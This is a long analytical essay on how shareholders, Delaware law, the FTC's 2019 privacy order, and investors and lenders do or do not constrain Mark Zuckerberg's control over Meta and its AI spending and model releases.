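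Shareholders might find better evidence in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Internal documents filed in that case allegedly show that Zuckerberg let minors use AI companions after safety staff warned of sexual or romantic conversations, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. Shareholders could cite such documents to show that he ignored a warning. To win an oversight claim against the other directors, they would also need to show that the warnings reached the board.

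### Releasing a model with a known hazard

Suppose Meta plans to publish the weights of a new model. Its testers find that people with modest skills could use the model to break into hospital networks, and that retraining removes the safeguards. Whether shareholders could successfully sue after an attack depends more on what the directors did about the hazard than on the hazard itself.

In the clearest case, a statute requires Meta to report the finding before release, and the directors decide not to report it because the fine is smaller than the expected profit. Delaware courts treat knowingly breaking the law as disloyal, even when directors do it to make shareholders richer. Neither the business judgment rule nor the charter's protection for careless directors applies. Shareholders could seek to recover Meta's fines and other losses from the violation.

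Now suppose that no statute applies, but the testers' warning appears in three successive reports to the audit and privacy committee, and the directors never discuss it. Shareholders could argue that the directors consciously ignored a central risk. They could cite Meta's own framework, which lists cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks the company must manage. But successful oversight claims have mostly involved companies that broke the law, and Meta could answer that this was a business risk. The directors could also point to the committee as proof that a monitoring system existed. A judge might let the suit proceed, but the shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored the reports rather than failed to understand them.

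In the third case, the directors read the warning, question the testers and hear from outside experts. They expect the release to earn $2 billion and put the chance of a serious attack at 5%. An attack would cost Meta $20 billion, so the expected cost is $1 billion and they approve the release. Other experts had put the chance at 20%, which would make the expected cost $4 billion, twice what the directors expect the release to earn. If an attack happened, a judge would not decide which estimate was better. The directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and broke no law, so the suit would probably fail before trial.

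*In re Citigroup* (2009) applied the same reasoning to the financial crisis. Shareholders said the bank's directors had missed clear signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. The court dismissed most of the case, including the oversight claim, because the duty does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk.

Zuckerberg would have somewhat less protection if he personally approved the release without properly informing himself. As chief executive he is also an officer, and Delaware does not let a charter shield officers from damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit. Shareholders would still have to show that asking the board to sue him would be futile. The *United Food* ruling suggests that his power to remove the directors would not be enough to show this.

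Timing is another obstacle. A judge can stop a stock plan because the company has to announce it in advance, but a suit over a hidden warning would begin only after people had downloaded the model.

### People who own no shares

A hospital that suffered the attack could not bring any of these claims. Meta's directors owe it no fiduciary duty, and only shareholders can bring a derivative suit. Buying stock afterward would not help, because a derivative plaintiff generally must have owned shares when the wrong occurred. Even if the hospital already owned shares, the damages would go to Meta.

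Those damages also depend on Meta's loss, not the hospital's. If the attack costs hospitals $10 billion and Meta nothing, there are no damages to recover in an oversight suit, even if the directors acted in bad faith.

Victims have to rely on other law, such as ordinary injury claims, or on a public official suing for them. These routes can be costly for the company. France 24's *‘Big Tobacco’ moment* (2026) reports that Meta faced a $1.4 trillion case over harm to children in August 2026. A large judgment could also cause the financial loss that shareholders need for a derivative suit, though this might take years.

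### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which made suits against controllers harder to win. Under earlier rulings, a controller who took a personal benefit could regain the protection of the business judgment rule only with approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. The *Match Group* decision had extended this requirement to more kinds of deals, and Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the concern that decision caused.

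Either approval is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*. Courts cannot award damages over a deal that meets the conditions or order it stopped, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). The law also strengthens the presumption that a director is disinterested if the board has found her independent under stock-exchange rules. Meta's board applies Nasdaq's narrow test to its own members, so its findings can make it harder for shareholders to challenge those members in court.

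SB 21 also limits shareholders' access to company records. They can usually obtain formal documents such as board minutes and the materials that directors received, but emails and text messages are harder to get. If Wang warned Zuckerberg about an AI model in a private message and the warning never appeared in the board papers, shareholders might not find the message in time to support their complaint.

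Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the law in a suit over a $117 million purchase involving the company's controller. He argued that the law took power from the Court of Chancery and eliminated existing claims. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. The law covers past conduct, but not cases pending by February 17, 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The privacy suit was therefore exempt, but the new Class C suit is not.

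### The second Class C plan in court

Shareholders filed ten suits against the plan Meta announced in October 2026. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports that the lead plaintiffs are the Californian teachers' fund CalSTRS and PFA, a Danish pension company. They say the directors gave in to undue pressure from a founder who, in words Dina quotes, "has always been fixated with his control".

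Meta says it needs the new non-voting stock to pay for AI. But its own filing shows that it could have raised about $700 billion in equity before Zuckerberg lost his majority (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). That weakens the claim that Meta needed non-voting stock soon. Still, a sum that large is no longer absurd for an AI company, and each sale of voting stock would have brought Zuckerberg closer to losing control.

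Because Class A shareholders did not vote on the plan, SB 21 protects it only if the members of the committee that negotiated it were disinterested and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. A ruling about the internet company Cloudflare shows that these requirements can be more than a formality.

Cloudflare's two founders held 50.3% of its votes in June 2026 and were on course to lose their majority by December. A special committee met eighteen times over six months and approved a plan to preserve their control. Laster blocked it on October 16. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* explains that the defendants won every argument about the statute's meaning, but the shareholders showed a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. Its members had used self-deleting Signal messages, and its banker's notes mentioned needing to "figure out the narrative".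 After one founder said he loved a particular structure, the committee pursued only that one.

Meta can argue that its committee really bargained, since the members asked for sunset clauses and talked of resigning. The shareholders can use the same facts to argue that the directors thought the plan was unfair and approved it because Zuckerberg threatened to leave California.

The test may change, and a narrower definition of good faith would help Meta. *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* (Rutz, 2026) reports that Laster allowed Cloudflare to appeal immediately on whether Delaware's older definition still applies after SB 21. The appeal was before the state's Supreme Court in late November.

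On November 4 the court scheduled an injunction hearing in the suit for early January, before the plan could take effect. Two weeks later Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that starts on April 19, 2027. Although the suit concerns share rights rather than the safety of Meta's AI, the agreement also delays a planned $60 billion stock sale to help fund AI, as CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports.

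The delay may not last. Google announced non-voting shares in April 2012 and faced a similar suit. Google settled by promising to compensate holders if the new stock traded at too large a discount, and issued the shares two years after announcing them, according to CNA.

### What a move to Texas could change

Reports that Meta might leave Delaware came less than two months before the state passed SB 21. The company was considering several states, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Discusses Reincorporating Its Business Outside Delaware* (2025). Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, acknowledges that Delaware's legislators were worried about companies leaving more generally. Meta can therefore benefit from competition between states without moving.

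Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve moving Meta's incorporation out of Delaware once the board proposes it. In a 2025 case about TripAdvisor, Delaware's Supreme Court applied the deferential business judgment rule to a similar decision by a controlled company, so other shareholders would have difficulty stopping him.

Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. A federal court upheld such a requirement in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*, according to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026). At Meta, 3% was about 76 million shares in April 2026, worth roughly $57 billion at the September price. BlackRock could meet that threshold alone, but most pension funds would have to join with many other shareholders. In Delaware, a shareholder with one share can bring a derivative suit. The Texas threshold would apply to an oversight suit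 about a dangerous model, but not to a class action like the one over Class C stock.

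## The governance rules the FTC imposed in 2019

Some people think the law matters more than whether a founder, ordinary shareholders or a mission body controls a company. Whoever has control can usually rewrite the company's internal rules, so on this view only public authority can bind them. Roy Austin, Meta's former head of civil rights, comes close to this view when he asks elected leaders to set rules for AI.

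The FTC used its 2019 settlement with Facebook to change the company's charter. Facebook had accepted an FTC order in 2012 that forbade it to mislead users about their privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the government alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

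The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) set a $5 billion penalty and committed Facebook to a new FTC order, which the agency issued in April 2020. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, according to the *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019). Facebook paid the penalty, so Zuckerberg bore the cost only through his shares.

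### How the order works

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) relies on a chain of reviews and reports. Suppose Meta wants to launch a feature that analyzes people's photos:

1. Before the launch, Meta must assess the risks to personal information, the safeguards against them, and whether it has told users enough or needs their consent. It must record its decision.
2. If the risk is material, Meta must also write a fuller statement. This has to list any safeguards the company knew about but didn't adopt, and explain why. Completely new products, products for minors and uses of health, financial or biometric data all count as material risks.
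3. Every quarter, privacy compliance officers report on these reviews to Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.
4. The assessor examines the whole privacy program and reports to the FTC every two years. The findings can't rest mainly on management's word.
5. At least once a quarter, a privacy committee of independent directors meets the assessor without management in the room.
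6. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify to the FTC, every quarter and every year, that Meta is complying.

Meta chooses the assessor, but both the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. The FTC and the Justice Department can each demand documents and sworn testimony on 14 days' notice.

In his quarterly certification, Zuckerberg states that the privacy program complies "in all material respects" and that Meta has corrected or disclosed every serious breach he knows of. He may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from staff and the quarterly summaries, so he doesn't have to investigate. Simons and colleagues point out that a false certification would expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties. Those penalties give him a strong reason not to lie, but they do little to uncover problems that nobody reports to him.

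The order lasts until April 2040. If the government files a new federal complaint alleging a violation, the order's 20-year term restarts from the filing date, unless the complaint fails.

### Where the order limits Zuckerberg's votes

Two of the order's rules restrict what Zuckerberg can do as a shareholder. The others below restrict the board and management.

| Decision | Ordinary rule | Rule under the order |
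|---|---|---|
| Removing a privacy committee member from the board because of her work on the committee | A majority of the votes, which Zuckerberg has | Two thirds of the votes |
| Repealing that protection | Zuckerberg and the board | Nobody, unless the FTC changes the order |
| Choosing the company's nominees for the board | The board | The board, but only from people whom an independent committee recommends |
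| Adding or removing members of the privacy committee | The board | The board, but only on the same committee's recommendation |
| Dismissing a privacy compliance officer | Management | A majority of the privacy committee |

The two-thirds rule is in Meta's charter. With the share counts of April 2026, the votes that Zuckerberg lacks are

(⅔ × 5,619,822,748) − 3,418,879,127 ≈ 327.7 million

Zuckerberg would need about 15% of the votes held by other shareholders to remove a protected director. Based on their last reported holdings, BlackRock and FMR together could not supply that many. The rule is therefore an exception to his control of the board, and he can't undo it with his own votes.

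However, the exception applies only when Zuckerberg wants to remove a director solely for good-faith work on the privacy committee. The charter also forbids him to use another reason as a pretext, but somebody would have to prove his motive. An ordinary majority could still remove a committee member who opposed him over the safety of an AI model, if the dispute had nothing to do with personal information.

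As worded, the rule also covers removal but not re-election. Meta's directors serve one-year terms, so Zuckerberg could wait for the next annual meeting and vote for someone else. The nominating committee decides whom the company nominates, but its members have special protection only if they also sit on the privacy committee.

The order's definition of independence is partly circular. A director counts as independent if the nominating committee sees no relationship that would interfere with her judgment, and the committee must itself consist of independent directors. The order does at least require such a committee, while Nasdaq's rules would let Meta go without one because it is a controlled company.

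### Two dissents and the majority's answer

The commission approved the settlement three to two, with the Republicans in favor and the Democrats against (Common Dreams, 2019). Rohit Chopra, one of the Democrats, objected that the privacy committee was "largely powerless". His *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) notes that the committee cannot veto any management decision and that its members owe their duty to shareholders, not to users. He also thought the two-thirds rule would matter little, because shareholders rarely remove directors between annual meetings and Zuckerberg would have no reason to try to remove members of such a weak committee.

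He complained more broadly that the order requires Facebook to document risks without limiting them. He compared this to asking carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts and then decide for themselves whether to install any. The compliance officers and the assessor have no benchmark for how much data is too much, so a company that completes its paperwork can pass. Weissman (2019) similarly argued in *With FTC Settlement, Expect Facebook to Violate Privacy Again and Again* that Facebook had merely repeated a promise to follow a privacy policy it could change at any time.

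Chopra also argued that the penalty might be smaller than Facebook's gain. In 2012 the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million for breaking an order, more than five times its estimated gain of $4 million. At that ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to a gain of about $890 million. Chopra believed Facebook had gained well over $5 billion, but he gave no calculation and criticized the majority for not offering one either. Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. The rise suggests investors had feared something worse, but it doesn't show how much Facebook had gained.

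Both dissenters wanted to pursue Zuckerberg himself. Chopra objected that the settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from claims under the 2012 order, although the majority cited no instance of the FTC questioning Zuckerberg under oath. Rebecca Slaughter, the other Democrat, doubted that the terms would have a "meaningful disciplining effect" and wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, according to NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019).

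The majority answered that a court would have given the FTC less. In the largest comparable case, a judge fined Dish Network $168 million, or 12% of its profits, although the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion. The FTC could not prove that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a judge would probably have left it unchanged. Nobody could realistically expect a judge to dismiss Zuckerberg or take away much of his voting power. The majority thought limits on data collection were a matter for Congress.

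The FTC majority mostly compared the settlement with what the agency could have won at trial, while Chopra mostly compared it with what would stop Facebook from doing the same thing again. The settlement may have been better than the likely result at trial and still too weak to prevent a repeat.

The order's text supports Chopra on one point, though. Simons and colleagues wrote that its provisions "extinguish" Zuckerberg's ability to make privacy decisions unilaterally. The order lets a privacy review end in rejection, but it doesn't forbid the chief executive from overruling the reviewers. Knowing that a record of the risk would go to the assessor and could reach the FTC might well deter him from doing so.

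### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking both the 2012 and the 2020 orders. JD Supra (2023) reports that the agency relied partly on the assessor's findings that Facebook had not met the requirements of its privacy program. The FTC considered the gaps broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public, according to TV Technology's *FTC Proposes Ban on Facebook Monetizing Youth Data*. The FTC (2023) also alleged that children using the Messenger Kids app could in some circumstances talk to people their parents had not approved. Meta called the action a "political stunt" and promised to fight it.

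The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, a restriction it had never sought against any company, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023). Common Dreams reported that the agency also proposed pausing new products and services, extending the order to companies that Meta merged with, and further restricting facial recognition.

The three commissioners then in office voted unanimously to start the proceeding, though one of them questioned whether the violations had enough to do with minors' data to justify the ban (Bedoya, 2023). *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, criticized the FTC for reopening its own order instead of going to federal court to prove that Meta had broken it. This concern is fair because the agency that makes the accusation in such a proceeding also decides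 the new terms, although a company can appeal.

The commission did not reject Meta's arguments against the proceeding until January 10, 2025, twenty months after the proceeding began. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) agreed with the decision but not with all of its reasoning. The decision settled a dispute about the FTC's authority but did not impose the new terms. It is unclear whether the agency was still pursuing them in late 2026. The reporting system brought problems to the FTC's attention, but the FTC spent well over a year establishing that it could act on them. A frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

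Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. Slaughter, who dissented in 2019, was later a party to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes an agency working under "new constitutional constraints". Zuckerberg can't use his shareholder votes to remove the order, but the more control a president has over the commissioners, the more enforcement depends on what that president wants from Meta. The order might go unenforced under a president who likes Zuckerberg.

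### Automated reviews and a merged committee

Press reports in 2025 said Meta planned to automate much of its product risk review. The order requires a privacy review before each launch but doesn't require a person to carry it out, so automation alone would not violate it. Automation could even help, since software can check every small change to a product, including those that tired employees might skip.

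The danger is greatest when Meta decides whether a risk is material. If software wrongly rates a risk as minor, nobody has to write the fuller statement, and the quarterly report only lists the case. The assessor is supposed to catch such errors by testing whether the safeguards work, but might take up to two years to report them to the FTC. Meta must also evaluate its privacy program when its operations change materially, and a switch from human to automated review would seem to qualify.

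In June 2025 Meta replaced its separate privacy committee with a combined audit and privacy committee. On its face, the 2019 order permitted this. It allowed Facebook either to create a new committee or to amend the charter of an existing one, as long as every member was independent and understood privacy and compliance. The committee must also meet at least four times a year and keep its required sessions with the assessor. The order did not restrict the committee to privacy work, although Simons and colleagues had described a committee "focused solely on privacy-related risks and Order compliance". It also did not require Meta to ask the FTC before merging the committees.

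It is harder to tell whether oversight became weaker. If the two old committees each held about half of their nine meetings in 2025, directors discussed privacy roughly as often after the merger as before. But the new committee's members must divide their time between privacy and many other subjects. Their legal duties on privacy have not changed. The number of meetings doesn't measure how closely they questioned anyone.

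The merger may have helped protect the committee members who oversee generative AI. Members of the combined committee should have the two-thirds protection because they do the privacy work that the order requires. That would make it harder for Zuckerberg to remove them for questioning how an AI product uses personal information, but not for questioning what else the product can do.

### How far the order reaches AI

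The order applies to AI wherever personal information is involved. It covers information "from or about an individual consumer", including photos, videos and locations. Training a model on Facebook users' photos uses that information, so Meta has to review the training beforehand. The same probably applies to personal details in text that Meta collects from other websites, since the definition isn't limited to Meta's own users.

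A chatbot that remembers conversations also needs a review, and a chatbot for teenagers or about health needs the fuller statement. Muse, the agent that reportedly exposed a user's iCloud photos, would have needed a review before it launched in September 2026.

The order also makes some of Meta's public statements enforceable, because it forbids the company from misrepresenting how it uses personal information. For example, the board has said that Meta does not use chatbot conversations about sensitive subjects such as health to choose ads. If that were false, the FTC could seek penalties for each violation.

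The 2019 order requires Meta to get users' express consent before sharing their private information with outsiders in ways that go well beyond their settings, but it does not generally require consent before Meta trains its own models on what they post. The ban proposed in 2023 would have stopped Meta from using minors' data for "enriching its own data models and algorithms", according to Quartz's *The FTC wants Meta to stop profiting off young users*.

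The order doesn't cover dangerous capabilities. Before Meta publishes a model's weights, its privacy review should consider whether anyone could extract personal details that the model memorized in training. But the order doesn't require Meta to consider whether the model could help someone break into a hospital network or make a pathogen, or whether people could lose control of it. A model with no personal information could pass the privacy review and still be too dangerous to publish. Zuckerberg's quarterly certification wouldn't mention the danger, and the assessor would have no duty to look for it.

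### What an AI order would need

Critics in 2019 and the FTC's 2023 proposals suggest how a similar order could restrain AI releases. Chopra's seat-belt comparison implies fixed limits, so an order based on it would forbid Meta from releasing a model above a stated level of danger, even if the company documented why it had accepted the risk. The assessor would also need a benchmark, such as a set of tests that a model must pass.

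Someone would need the power to stop a release. Chopra complained that the privacy committee had no veto, and he doubted that directors who depend on Zuckerberg would use one. In *FTC Fails to Protect Privacy in Facebook decision*, Chester proposed an independent panel of experts with authority to review all of Facebook's new products for at least five years. Such a panel would have to see each open-weight model before Meta published it. The pause on new products that the FTC proposed in 2023 would give Meta a strong reason to fix its safety program quickly, since every launch would wait until it did. Zuckerberg would object that such delays help foreign rivals, and a slow or overcautious panel could hold back useful models.

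Penalties would have to exceed what Meta gained from a violation, as Chopra argued, and the investigation would have to include the executives who made the decision. The FTC also proposed extending the order to companies that Meta merges with, because a merger could otherwise bring in AI development that the order didn't cover.

The hardest requirement to meet is a legal basis. The FTC obtained the 2019 terms because it had evidence that Facebook had broken an earlier order, and Facebook agreed to them to avoid a trial. Meta has signed voluntary commitments on dangerous AI, including the White House accord, but breaking a voluntary commitment does not give the FTC the same power. The agency might sue if Meta deceived the public about its safety tests, but it could not require the tests just because it thought them wise. The FTC majority wrote in 2019 that the agency can get only what it can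 win in court or negotiate. A general limit on releasing dangerous models would therefore have to come from Congress.

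## Whether investors and lenders restrain Meta's AI spending

The FTC order sets no limit on what Meta spends on AI. Investors and lenders could set one in practice, because Meta can no longer pay for its plans out of what it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash, while its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion (Meta, 2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after those investments, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

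Investors and lenders can influence a company without votes by charging more for their money or refusing to provide it. So far they have made it more expensive for Meta to raise money, but there has been little sign since 2022 that they have reduced its AI spending.

### How a falling share price reaches Zuckerberg

A fall in Meta's share price reduces Zuckerberg's own wealth, which Geo News puts at about $225 billion. When the shares fell about 7% on October 22, 2026, his 13.4% stake lost roughly $16 billion in value. But he doesn't have to sell, and a lower price doesn't reduce his votes.

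A fall in Meta's share price also cuts its employees' pay, because a stock grant is usually a fixed number of shares. Someone who received $100,000 of Meta stock at the start of 2022 held about $36,000 worth by the end of that year. Meta can make up the difference with bigger grants, but then it has to issue more shares. Gerut reports that Meta's stock-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

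A lower share price also makes acquisitions and fundraising more expensive. In October 2026 Meta sold 40 million Class A shares at $625 each to raise $25 billion. At the September 24 closing price of about $778, it would have needed to sell only about 32 million.

A low share price can also reduce Zuckerberg's control, because Meta has to issue more voting shares. Those 40 million will lower his voting power slightly, from 60.6% to about 60.2%. Meta could raise roughly $700 billion of equity before he lost his majority, but every 10% fall in the share price reduces that amount by about $70 billion. Meta used to offset dilution by buying back stock, which helped to raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013, but it has bought none for four quarters. Issuing non-voting Class C stock instead of voting shares would avoid diluting his votes.

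Finally, doubts about whether AI spending will pay off can raise the interest rate that lenders charge. A higher rate makes each new data center more expensive, regardless of who controls the shareholder votes.

### What Meta did after each fall

The table shows Meta's sharpest share price falls after earnings reports since 2022 and how its shares moved after every report in 2026. *Meta Stock Has Dropped the Day After 3 Straight Earnings Reports* (finanzen.at, 2026) gives the 2026 percentages. The changes in market value for that year are estimates based on the number of shares.

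| Date | What Meta had reported | One-day move | Change in value | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2022 | A weak revenue forecast and a $10 billion loss on the metaverse | −26% | −$230 billion | Trimmed its forecast of total expenses by $3 billion |
| October 27, 2022 | Falling revenue and plans for up to $39 billion of capital expenditure in 2023 | −25% | −$85 billion | Cut jobs and, later, capital expenditure |
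| April 25, 2024 | A higher forecast for capital expenditure, up to $40 billion | −11% | −$130 billion | Spent $39.2 billion |
| October 30, 2025 | At least $70 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, and faster growth to come | −11% | −$214 billion | Planned $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 |
| January 29, 2026 | That plan, with strong revenue | +10% | Over +$150 billion | Raised the plan |
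| April 30, 2026 | First-quarter results | −9% | Over −$100 billion | Kept spending; the plan had reached $130 billion to $145 billion before October |
| July 30, 2026 | Second-quarter results | −8% | Over −$100 billion | Raised the bottom of the range to $135 billion |
| October 22, 2026 | That range and negative free cash flow | −7% | About −$117 billion | Sold $37.5 billion of stock and $15 billion of bonds |

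Capital expenditure fell only once in this period, from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. It then rose to $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is nearly double the 2025 figure.

Some of these falls had causes besides spending. In February 2022 Meta also reported its first drop in daily users and warned that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion of revenue that year. In October 2025 a change in American tax law led Meta to record a one-time charge of nearly $16 billion, which cut its profit for the quarter to $2.7 billion. Even if investors had treated the whole charge as lost cash, it would explain only about 7% of the $214 billion fall.

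Investors' reaction to Meta's October 2026 results is harder to attribute to AI spending. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. The results also included a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, though Meta had announced that settlement in August. Technology stocks also fell generally the next day, with the Nasdaq 100 down 2.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Meta sehr schwach* (2026).

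A fall of 2.4% would have cost Meta about $43 billion, and the penalty could account for at most $25 billion more. That leaves roughly $50 billion of the day's loss, and the order of events suggests that AI costs explain much of it. The penalty and the settlement were already public when Meta's shares rose more than 5% in evening trading after the results came out. The shares lost nearly all of that gain after the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that expanding Muse would require "significant investment", according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a repost of market commentary. Worries about AI spending may also have caused part of the wider fall in technology stocks.

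January 2026 was an exception, when Meta announced a plan to spend far more than in 2025 and its shares rose 10%. Investors accept a large increase when they believe revenue will grow fast enough to pay for it, so a fall in the share price doesn't necessarily mean they object to AI spending itself.

### Why pressure worked better in 2022

Two days before Meta's October 2022 results, Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. He asked Meta to cut its staff by at least a fifth, reduce annual capital expenditure by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion, and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two weeks after the results, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, about 13% of its staff. The following February, it lowered its forecast for 2023 capital expenditure, and its shares rose 23% the next day. In March it announced another 10,000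 job cuts.

Zuckerberg thus did much of what Gerstner wanted on staff and data centers, but not on the metaverse. Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, lost about $16 billion in 2023, more than in 2022 and over three times Gerstner's limit. The timing of the cuts suggests that investors influenced them but doesn't prove it, because Meta had already slowed its hiring, and it attributed the lower capital expenditure partly to a cheaper data-center design.

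Meta cut spending in 2026 too, but not on AI. In September it had 15% fewer employees than a year earlier, had stopped buying back stock, and planned to move money from Reality Labs mainly into AI. In both 2022 and 2026, Zuckerberg protected the project he cared about most. The 2022 project was a small enough share of Meta's costs that he could satisfy investors by cutting elsewhere. AI now accounts for most of Meta's capital expenditure, so cuts elsewhere have much less effect.

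Growth is probably the main reason investors have pushed less hard since. Meta's revenue was shrinking by 4% a year when the shares fell in October 2022, but growing by 26% in the third quarter of 2026. The company says its AI investments already bring in substantial extra advertising revenue. Although the shares were falling, at least 13 brokerages raised their price targets after the October 2026 results, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs*. The pressure on staff was also far milder, as Meta's stock was down only about 3% for the year in late October 2026, compared with a loss of almost two thirds in 2022.

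Free cash flow was slightly positive in the third quarter of 2022 and negative in the same quarter of 2026, so by that measure Meta had more reason to cut spending in 2026. But its operations now produce more than three times as much cash as in 2022, so it could restore a large surplus within months by spending less. That makes a deficit look less alarming to investors and lenders.

Rivals' spending also matters. Few other large companies were spending heavily on the metaverse in 2022, so investors could treat it as Zuckerberg's personal project. But Visible Alpha, a research firm whose figures Gerut cites, expects technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Investors who sell Meta shares to avoid AI spending will find it at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet too.

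The comparison also weakens the argument that Meta spends so much because nobody can outvote its founder. Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and its free cash flow has turned negative as well. If all Meta shares had equal votes, the company might have spent somewhat less, but it would have faced the same rivals and many of the same investors.

### Bonds and the Hyperion data center

Meta issued its first bonds in 2022. It has since borrowed much more, selling $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and $25 billion in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). It sold the 2025 bonds on the day its shares fell 11%.

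Stock and bond buyers had good reason to disagree that day. A shareholder loses if Meta spends $100 billion on data centers that earn too little. A bondholder gets the same interest whether or not the data centers succeed, as long as Meta can pay. Meta's advertising revenue makes payment very likely, so lenders can be comfortable with a plan that shareholders think is wasteful.

Meta financed Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana, through a joint venture it set up in October 2025 with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture pays for the development, which costs about $27 billion, mostly with borrowed money, and leases the finished buildings to Meta. The first lease lasts only four years, and Meta can extend it. If Meta leaves early, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the buildings' value, up to a limit.

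The arrangement lets Meta use a huge data center without borrowing the full cost. It also makes it easier for Meta to leave later by not renewing the lease, though it might owe a large payment. The venture's lenders depend on Meta's rent and that guarantee. Their claims are on the venture and its property, so they have no say in which AI models Meta trains there.

Credit analysts count leases among Meta's obligations. S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies on how likely they are to repay their debts, said Meta's leverage (debt and similar commitments compared with yearly earnings) had risen mainly because the company leases data-center capacity.

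### What lenders can demand

Holders of Meta's ordinary bonds have no votes. They are entitled to interest and repayment, and could demand early repayment if Meta missed a payment. Companies with Meta's credit rating can usually sell bonds that set no limit on their spending or total debt. Lenders can therefore influence Meta mainly before each new loan, when they can ask for a higher rate or refuse to lend.

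On October 22, 2026, the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record, as Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months* reports. Eight days later, S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, a warning that it might cut the rating. S&P expected Meta to run cash deficits of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending*.

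S&P also doubted that Meta would respond to pressure, saying it was "less certain that it will curtail its spending as previously anticipated." Meta disputed S&P's view that it has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. Moody's, another rating agency, was less concerned and still expected Meta to hold more cash than debt.

Meta sold another $15 billion of bonds on November 3. CoinGape's *Meta Launches First Ever Euro Denominated Bond Offering* reports that investors ordered $58 billion worth, below the $96 billion at the peak of the April sale but nearly four times the amount on offer. The 30-year bonds paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, compared with about 1.3 points in April.

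That increase costs Meta little. Even if the extra 0.9 points applied to the whole $15 billion, it would add $135 million a year in interest, about a tenth of 1% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. CoinGape cites a fund manager who said that the bond market was trying to discipline technology companies with higher rates and that the companies were willing to pay them.

Shareholders supplied money in October on similar terms. Meta announced a stock sale four days after the 7% fall and then enlarged it. The final amounts were $25 billion of Class A stock and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, which later convert into common stock (*Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln*, 2026). Investors got a lower price than they would have paid in September, but no promise that Meta would spend less. The shares ended that week down more than 4%, their fifth straight weekly fall, according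 to UA.News' *S&P cuts Meta outlook over AI spending*.

Meta also protected itself against a further fall in its share price by using forward sales. Banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, while Meta delivers new shares and collects the money later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) says Meta can wait until November 2027 to complete the deal, so it can receive close to the October 2026 price even if investors think much less of its plans by then.

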